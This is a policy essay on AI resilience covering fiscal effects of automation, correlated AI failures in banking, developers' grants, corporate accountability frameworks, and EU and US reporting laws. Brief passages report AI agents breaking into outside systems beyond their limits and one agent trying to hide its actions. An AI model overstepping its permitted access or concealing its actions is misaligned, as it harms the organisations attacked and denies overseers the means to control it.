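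*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller calculation for the European Union. In its main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger, but if public services grow as people demand, the deficit still rises by nearly one percentage point of total income, almost entirely because of the shift away from wages. If governments hold services fixed, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. Countries with a bigger gap between taxes on labour and on capital are more exposed, so the deficit rises more than three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands. If foreigners supply the extra capital, budgets can worsen even with fixed services, because income paid abroad escapes some domestic taxes.

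One extra point of deficit is an ordinary budget problem, and gradual automation of this kind gives governments years to deal with it. But Bastani and colleagues assume that everyone who loses a task to AI finds other work, and in their main scenario wages rise. They say their results understate the pressure on budgets if governments have to pay more in benefits. We can therefore learn little from their model about a sudden loss of income, which is what would justify calling this a security problem.

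Governments could rely less on taxing wages. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveys proposals to tax consumption, capital, computing power or AI services, or to take public stakes in AI companies. The usual objection is that such a tax shrinks the thing it taxes, and the International Monetary Fund has warned that taxing AI "could stifle productivity". *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tested the objection in a model. When companies responded to a levy by supplying less AI, the levy still raised money, but 5% to 25% less than if they had not responded, and output fell to about 78% of its untaxed level. A consumption tax would not single out AI, and it would reach income from any source once someone spent it in the country. However, it takes a larger share of poor people's incomes unless benefits rise to match.

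### How many banks could fail together

If one bank's systems fail, its customers can use another bank's card, unless every bank's systems fail at once, which is more likely when many banks rely on the same supplier. If most banks in a country used one company's AI to check payments for fraud and it stopped working on a payday, each of them would have to block payments or let them through unchecked. If they blocked payments, employers couldn't pay wages, and people who heard that banks weren't paying might rush to withdraw their money. A central bank could lend cash to sound banks during the panic, but that wouldn't get the fraud checks working again.

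Shared software also helps attackers, since one flaw can let them into many banks, much as the flaw at Optimizely exposed many of its customers' websites. A second AI supplier gives banks only partial protection, because suppliers can fail at the same time, as three did in September 2026.

Similar AI systems could also do damage while working as designed. Suppose 100 funds each hold $1 billion of the same bonds, and buyers can absorb $5 billion of them a day without a big fall in price. If the funds use different methods, perhaps five sell on a bad day and little happens. If 60 of them use models that respond to news in the same way, they try to sell $60 billion at once, 12 times what buyers can absorb in a day. The price drops, the models respond by continuing to sell, and banks that hold the bonds lose money too. No single fund has made an obvious mistake, and none can easily see how many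 others use the same model.

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published 12 draft practices for banks, insurers and investment firms. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that banks are quickly adopting AI for fraud detection and credit risk but are more cautious about using it for core financial decisions. Large asset managers and trading firms adopted machine learning early, so the risk of many firms selling at the same time probably arises first among them. The draft advises firms to give their boards clear responsibility for AI, rate the risk of each use and keep people overseeing it. It also advises them to include AI-related attacks in their cyber exercises, check whether they depend too heavily on a few suppliers, and plan for a supplier's failure.

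None of this is binding. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden nevertheless expects the practices to influence supervisors, and advises financial firms to keep a central list of the AI they use. European rules already go further on suppliers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to keep a register of their technology contracts and test their systems, and has let authorities oversee suppliers they consider critical.

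Advice to individual banks can't solve the problem of shared suppliers. If each bank sensibly chooses the most reliable supplier, together they create a single point of failure. Only an authority that collects all the banks' supplier registers can see that they depend on the same company. It could then run an exercise in which the most popular supplier is unavailable for a day and every bank has to keep making payments. To test trading, it could give the most widely used models the same bad news and count how many would sell.

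### What developers can contribute

Developers' most useful contribution is information about how people use their models. The finding that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where AI does tasks for its users depends on data from Anthropic, which links requests to its model Claude with occupations. But these data cover only one company's users, Claude itself classifies the requests, and Anthropic decides what to publish. The data also don't show whether anyone lost a job. A statistics agency could find out by matching usage data from several developers with wage records, if the developers reported their data in the same form and the agency protected people's privacy.

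Developers know early what their next models can do, and it would help a benefits office or a bank supervisor to hear this months ahead. But developers have no special skill at predicting how employers will respond. Fairlie and Wu note that Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while Sam Altman has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Governments should ask developers for test results and leave employment forecasts to people who study labour markets.

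Developers can also give money, and some already have economic programmes. Grants could pay for trials of retraining, which would fill a gap, provided that the donor doesn't choose the questions or hold back unwelcome results. A company could also promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Such a promise might be worth a lot one day, but governments can't use it to pay benefits now.

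Only governments can raise taxes, guarantee an income to everyone who qualifies, or make a bank disclose its suppliers. They can also decide how to respond before a shock comes. For example, a legislature could pass a law that extends unemployment benefits and opens them to first-time jobseekers once hiring in occupations exposed to AI falls by a set amount. Developers' data could help to choose the occupations, but official wage records should trigger the payments. Otherwise a developer could delay them by changing how it calculates its figures.

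## What developers now do for society's defence, and what the law requires

An AI developer can fund a pathogen-detection laboratory or give a water utility free software without anyone's permission, though it can't extend unemployment benefits or order banks to name their suppliers. Several developers have begun to offer this kind of help, so far mostly as money and access to their models. The law mostly requires them to test, secure and report on their own systems. These contributions and legal duties leave out much of the work that a small utility or a volunteer programmer has to do by hand.

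### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The largest promises come from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It owns 26% of the company, a stake worth around $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience combined, with no time frame (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, 2026). In March 2026 the foundation promised at least $1 billion within a year for causes including medical research, jobs and children's mental health. Some months later Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants.

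Only the $130 million is for resilience alone. The foundation has announced a larger total for other purposes, including $100 million to fight Alzheimer's disease and $250 million for research on "economic futures" (Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*). It has also promised community groups two rounds of $50 million. The first went mostly to 208 organisations in December 2025 (OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*). The second is for 163 social-service, arts and journalism groups that want to explore what AI can do for them (OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)). A further $50 million programme with the Rockefeller Foundation will help cities use AI in public services. Helping more organisations adopt AI is different from helping them withstand its failures, though these may all be good causes.

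The clearest example of a resilience grant is $17.2 million for the detection team at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The team sequences all the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, so it can detect a virus that isn't on any list of known threats. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* explains that going from a sample to a usable result takes 14 days, and that the grant should cut this to three within a year. Most of the gain will come from faster transport, automated laboratory work and quicker data processing. The money will also extend swab collection to three more cities and pay outside consultants to look for ways an attacker could evade the system.

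If infections doubled every three days, an outbreak would grow almost 13-fold in the 11 days saved. But a warning helps only if a health agency acts on it. The grant pays for a demonstration, which governments could decide to expand. SecureBio says a system large enough to protect a country would need far more money.

SecureBio also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks, so the grant creates a possible conflict of interest. The grant's terms restrict the money to detection work, which has separate leadership and budgets from model testing, and put no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may publish. Other donors could copy these terms, but the terms can't remove the conflict entirely, because an organisation that hopes for a second grant still has a reason not to annoy the donor.

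SecureBio's grant is about 13% of the $130 million. On 1 October the OpenAI Foundation's home page still showed Zaremba's essay as its latest news on resilience and listed no resilience grantees, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the money has reached recipients. Still, the foundation's giving has grown quickly from about $7.6 million in 2024, which included $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for alignment research.

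OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, so $130 million is a little over one day's revenue. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that the company expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion for 2026. The $1 billion promised for all the foundation's programmes is roughly 3% of the 2026 figure.

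This comparison is a better guide to the size of the grants than to what OpenAI could afford. The company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, and the foundation's wealth is mostly shares that it would have to sell or borrow against. A fairer comparison may be with the rule that American private foundations spend about 5% of their investment assets each year. That rule may not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, but 5% of $130 billion would be $6.5 billion, more than six times what the foundation promised for the year.

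The foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's success. A rule that delayed OpenAI's models could make the foundation poorer, even though the foundation funds protection against those models. Because it controls the company, its decisions about what OpenAI releases may do more for society's safety than any grant. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, made a similar point to Beaty, saying that whether the product serves humanity matters as much as where the money goes.

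### Free access and smaller gifts

OpenAI the company contributes mostly in kind. Its $1 billion commitment to Daybreak, a programme for operators of essential services, consists of subsidised access to its tools, training and technical support (The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*). Anthropic similarly promised up to $100 million in usage credits for Project Glasswing, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

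A dollar of free access usually costs the developer less than a dollar. If running a model costs 40 cents for every dollar the developer charges, $1 billion of free use costs it $400 million, and less if some recipients would never have paid. Recipients may also need something else more than access. Open-source maintainers already have more reports of flaws than they can handle, so Anthropic's $4 million could help them more than the credits.

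OpenAI has made a comparable offer in biology. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes access to the company's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence and pandemic preparedness. Vetting is sensible because someone designing a pathogen could want the same help as someone designing a vaccine.

The company's cash grants are much smaller. In August 2026 it chose 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and societal resilience (OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026)). The projects share $1 million, or about $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million more, and the recipients include the American Enterprise Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to Chalfant's *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (2026). Think tanks like these also advise governments on AI rules, so they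 need protections like SecureBio's even when the grants are small.

For comparison, in February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent safety research that Britain's AI Security Institute created. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the fund totals more than £27 million and that OpenAI has no influence over which projects the fund supports. Comparing this grant with the foundation's $130 million doesn't show that OpenAI spends far more on resilience than on safety research, because most of its safety research happens inside the company and the $130 million covers some model safety too.

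Other developers have concentrated on computer security. By 2024 Google's charitable arm had committed more than $25 million to clinics at American universities, where students give schools, small hospitals and local utilities free help with their security. That year Microsoft began offering rural American hospitals free security assessments and discounts of up to 75% on its security products. Meta gives away software that checks the inputs and outputs of AI models, which helps people who build on open-weight models but does little for a hospital that doesn't use them. The leading developers also fund joint work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats and a laboratory study funded with Sentinel Bio. The prompts test what models can do, so they are closer to safety research than to resilience.

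Small operators lack staff, and the students in Google's clinics come closest to filling that gap. A hospital with nobody to install security software gains little from a discount on it. None of these programmes pays for a town's spare pump controller or a second person on the night shift.

### How to judge a company's contribution

A company can donate security tools while selling products that create new dangers, so a total of its donations is incomplete. Simons and colleagues tried to assess both the donations and the dangers. They adapted a framework that Gandhi and colleagues had designed for countries so that it applies to companies that sell AI agents. Their version has 16 indicators in three groups.

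| Capacity | What it means for a company | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | How far its products expose society to harm | How widely customers use its agents; how much agents may do alone; whether it presents them as workers; which uses it forbids |
| Coping | What helps people respond to a failure | Ways to stop an agent; records of its actions; human review of risky decisions; repair of harm |
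| Adaptive | What makes later failures rarer or milder | Agent identities and permissions; public incident reports; rewards for finding flaws; risk thresholds; capability tests; outside red teaming; defensive tools for others; controls for customers |

Simons and colleagues took most of these indicators from a list of priority measures for managing AI agents, written at the University of California, Berkeley. That list was meant for companies managing risk and included little on background vulnerability or lasting changes to society, so Simons and colleagues added indicators for how critical a company's deployments are and for AI tools that help others defend themselves. Half of the 16 indicators still fall under adaptive capacity, so anyone who simply counted them would give a company more credit for preventing failures than for helping people recover.

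The paper tests the framework on Microsoft, partly because the company publishes an unusually large amount, which makes any gaps more significant. On vulnerability, it finds that Microsoft encourages customers to move from AI assistants to highly autonomous "digital workers", and that many risky uses trigger an internal notice rather than a ban. On coping, the company's documents describe detailed logs and software that blocks risky actions, but they contain no commitment to an emergency shutdown. They usually use "remediation" to mean fixing a security problem, and they include no promise to compensate people harmed by an agent.

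On adaptive capacity, Microsoft did well on testing and on controlling what each agent may do. But it does not rule out deploying a model that reaches its most dangerous risk tier, which includes fully automating AI research, though such a model would get further review and mitigation. Its statement that AI malfunctions caused no "incident-level events" in 2024 is hard to interpret without a definition of that term. Its red team is separate from the product teams but still inside the company, so Simons and colleagues considered new testing agreements with American and British government institutes the clearest step towards outside scrutiny.

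Simons and colleagues found 15 passages from Microsoft on repairing errors, one of the highest counts, but none contained a commitment to people outside the company. The number of relevant passages was therefore a poor guide to what Microsoft had promised, so someone has to read and interpret each one. The researchers haven't yet tested whether independent readers would agree. They also don't know whether companies that do well on these indicators have fewer or milder incidents.

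Relying on public documents also favours companies that write a lot. A company with good defences that published little about them would look worse than one that described plans it never carried out. Simons and colleagues handle this fairly by treating silence as missing evidence, though they think an undisclosed measure is less likely to exist than a disclosed one. I would add an indicator for how quickly a company warns the organisations it has harmed, since none of the 16 directly covers this and OpenAI took months in the Australian case.

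### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's agents had done what the second promise rules out that summer. The accord is voluntary, so breaking it would embarrass a company but would not lead to a fine.

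The promise's value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish. An auditor who checks only that a company has a written policy would have missed the summer's break-ins, because the agents exceeded their limits in practice. An auditor who can examine test records might have found the Australian breach earlier. The promise also covers only the companies' own systems, so keeping it would do nothing about criminals who use an open-weight model.

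Greg Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI. He and his wife have given $25 million, more than SecureBio's grant, to Leading the Future, the political group that backs candidates who favour light regulation. The group is trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI says the donation was personal, and the group says it wants a strong national framework. The New York Times reported that the Brockmans later withdrew a pledge of another $25 million. Critics at Guardrails Alliance, a rival political group, accuse some industry leaders of supporting regulation only in words. Whatever the Brockmans intended, a voluntary accord is a weak substitute for a law, because signatories can leave when it becomes expensive.

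### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts the most direct legal duties on developers. Since August 2025, anyone placing a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to document it, give deployers the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-weight models are exempt from the documentation requirement. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations pose systemic risks. Their developers must also test them, reduce those risks, protect the models and the computers they run on, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

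Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue, the limit would be about $1 billion. The law's main weakness is that it is vague. It requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and a developer and a regulator could disagree about which of RAND's five levels that means. A voluntary code of practice adds some details. It gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure once they know their model was involved, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused.

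The Cyber Resilience Act covers companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU, from browsers to pump controllers. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. From 11 December 2027, new products must go on sale without known exploitable flaws, and makers must provide security updates for at least five years in most cases. The update period should reflect how long customers will use the product, which matters for equipment that a water company keeps for 20 years.

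Another rule in the act could shorten the backlog of open-source repairs. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will have to tell whoever maintains it and share the code for any fix it writes. At present a company can fix its own copy without telling the maintainers, who are left to find and fix the flaw themselves. The rule won't give volunteer maintainers more time to review fixes, though. Volunteers who earn nothing from their software have no duties under the act, and the nonprofit organisations that support such projects have only light ones. That is fair to them, but it means nobody has a legal duty to repair a program that no company sells.

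The NIS2 Directive applies to medium-sized and large operators (generally those with at least 50 staff) in sectors such as energy, health, water, transport and public administration. They must manage their security risks, plan for incidents, keep backups, prepare for recovery and check their suppliers. PwC found several of these measures missing or weak at Ireland's health service in 2021. Operators must also send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and their managers can be held responsible for failures. Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, but in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of them for not fully doing so. NIS2 doesn't fund any of this, so a public hospital's compliance depends on its health ministry's budget.

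### What American states require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must include how they secure unreleased model weights, but the law sets no minimum level of security. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

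Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the summer's break-ins caused neither. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's agent tried to hide its actions in the Hugging Face attack, so that case might arguably qualify. The Australian breach looks even less likely to. If it had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 27 August, two weeks before the company told the agency.

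New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers but gives them 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The risk of bad publicity or a lawsuit will probably influence large developers more than the fines. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

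| Law | Who must report | Who receives the report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models | AI Office and national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours |
| NIS2 | Medium-sized and large operators | National authority or response team | 24 hours |
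| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | State oversight office | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

A European water company generally gets less time to report an attack than a developer whose model carried it out. The developer may need longer to work out what its agents did, but it could send an early warning first and the details later, as the 24-hour rules in Europe allow organisations to do. None of the five laws specifically requires a developer to warn the organisation its agents have attacked. A regulator could pass the warning on, but it might be in another country and not know whom to contact.

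Leading the Future supports at least one Senate candidate who wants federal law to block state AI rules. Developers reasonably complain that 50 different laws would be hard to follow. But if Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, developers would no longer have most of the few binding duties they have now. Keith reports that the risk of AI-assisted attacks has put pressure on the next Congress to write safeguards.

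### A federal plan from 2024

In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security tried to divide up the work by publishing a framework of roles for AI in critical infrastructure. An advisory board that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft helped write it. Cloud companies were to secure the computers AI runs on and watch for suspicious customers. Developers were to test models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. Operators were to keep people involved in important decisions and tell the public how they used AI. The framework also included roles for researchers, consumer groups and public agencies.

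The framework was voluntary and was active policy for about two months. In January 2025 the new Trump administration revoked the executive order behind the board and ended the memberships of the department's advisory committees. Companies could still follow the framework, but nobody was left to check whether they did. A later administration could reuse the division of roles, which was mostly sensible, but it would last longer if Congress wrote the important parts into law.

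### Whether to designate AI as critical infrastructure

The US government recognises 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, such as energy, water, health care and information technology. Each has a lead agency that shares warnings and helps companies plan. ARI, the advocacy group, wants AI added to the list, with CISA as its lead agency. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) summarises ARI's argument that AI is already part of many public and private services, so one attack could spread across several industries. ARI thinks the United States is particularly exposed because so many leading AI companies and data centres are there. Designation would give the sector access to federal security resources and tools.

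Critical infrastructure designation could also help with incident reporting. A 2022 law requires CISA to write rules under which certain organisations in critical infrastructure sectors must report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, and developers in a designated sector could more easily come under those rules. But designation might change less than it appears to, because many data centres and software companies may already belong to the information technology sector.

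The practical objection in SC Media's account is about who would be in charge, since the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy and a new lead agency would have to work around them. CISA is the natural candidate for cybersecurity, but it has less reason to know about dangers that arise in training a model.

A stronger reason for doubt is that designation has achieved little in other sectors. Water has been a designated sector for decades, yet many water systems still have serious weaknesses, and the EPA withdrew its rule on state checks after a court challenge. Designation makes it easier to organise help, but it doesn't provide money for repairs or require anyone to make them.

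Designating AI as critical infrastructure could also conflict with the advice to keep essential services able to run without it. Governments try to keep critical infrastructure running, and an official who had spent years protecting AI systems from disruption might hesitate to shut one down. ARI's broad definition of the sector covers frontier models, data centres and specialised hardware. A narrower designation would cover only the AI services that hospitals, grids or banks can't quickly replace, and would require those customers to have a fallback. I think the narrower version is worth trying, because it would direct help to where an AI failure would do the most damage and give regulators a reason to reduce those customers' dependence on AI.

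### Who bears each duty

Since 2018, American law has required water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and write emergency plans. Most of the country's water systems are smaller and therefore exempt. The larger ones must assess their weaknesses but don't necessarily have to fix them.

Protecting elections falls mainly to people other than AI developers. In February 2024 about 20 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised to detect and label deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a $2 million fund to teach voters and vulnerable groups about AI. In the EU, the largest online platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake generally has to disclose it. In the United States, the communications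 regulator confirmed in 2024 that limits on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI-generated voices, such as the fake Biden voice used in New Hampshire. These rules deal with forgery and distribution but do little about a chatbot that openly argues for a candidate, which the persuasion experiments suggest could be more effective.

The table shows how the main duties stood at the beginning of December 2026.

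| Duty | Who does it voluntarily | Who must do it by law | What nobody has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing models | Leading developers, to differing levels; six companies have promised audits | Developers of the most capable models in the EU; in California, large developers must publish and follow their own plans | Meet a specific minimum level of security |
| Early access for defenders | OpenAI and Anthropic, for the organisations they select | No one | Give access to small or foreign operators |
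| Incident notice | Developers that contact their agents' victims, sometimes months late | Developers to regulators; operators and software makers to authorities in the EU | Warn the organisation that an AI agent attacked |
| Funding | The OpenAI Foundation; developers, mostly through free access and discounts | Operators and governments, for their own systems | Pay for small operators' staff and spare parts, or for open-source maintainers |
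| Repair of infrastructure | Volunteers, software makers and some Glasswing partners | Medium-sized and large operators in the EU; makers of software and devices sold there from December 2027 | Repair the smallest utilities' equipment or software that no company sells |
| Election protection | Developers, through their own rules on political use | Large platforms and makers of deepfakes in the EU; callers who use AI voices in the United States | Limit or disclose how chatbots persuade individual voters |
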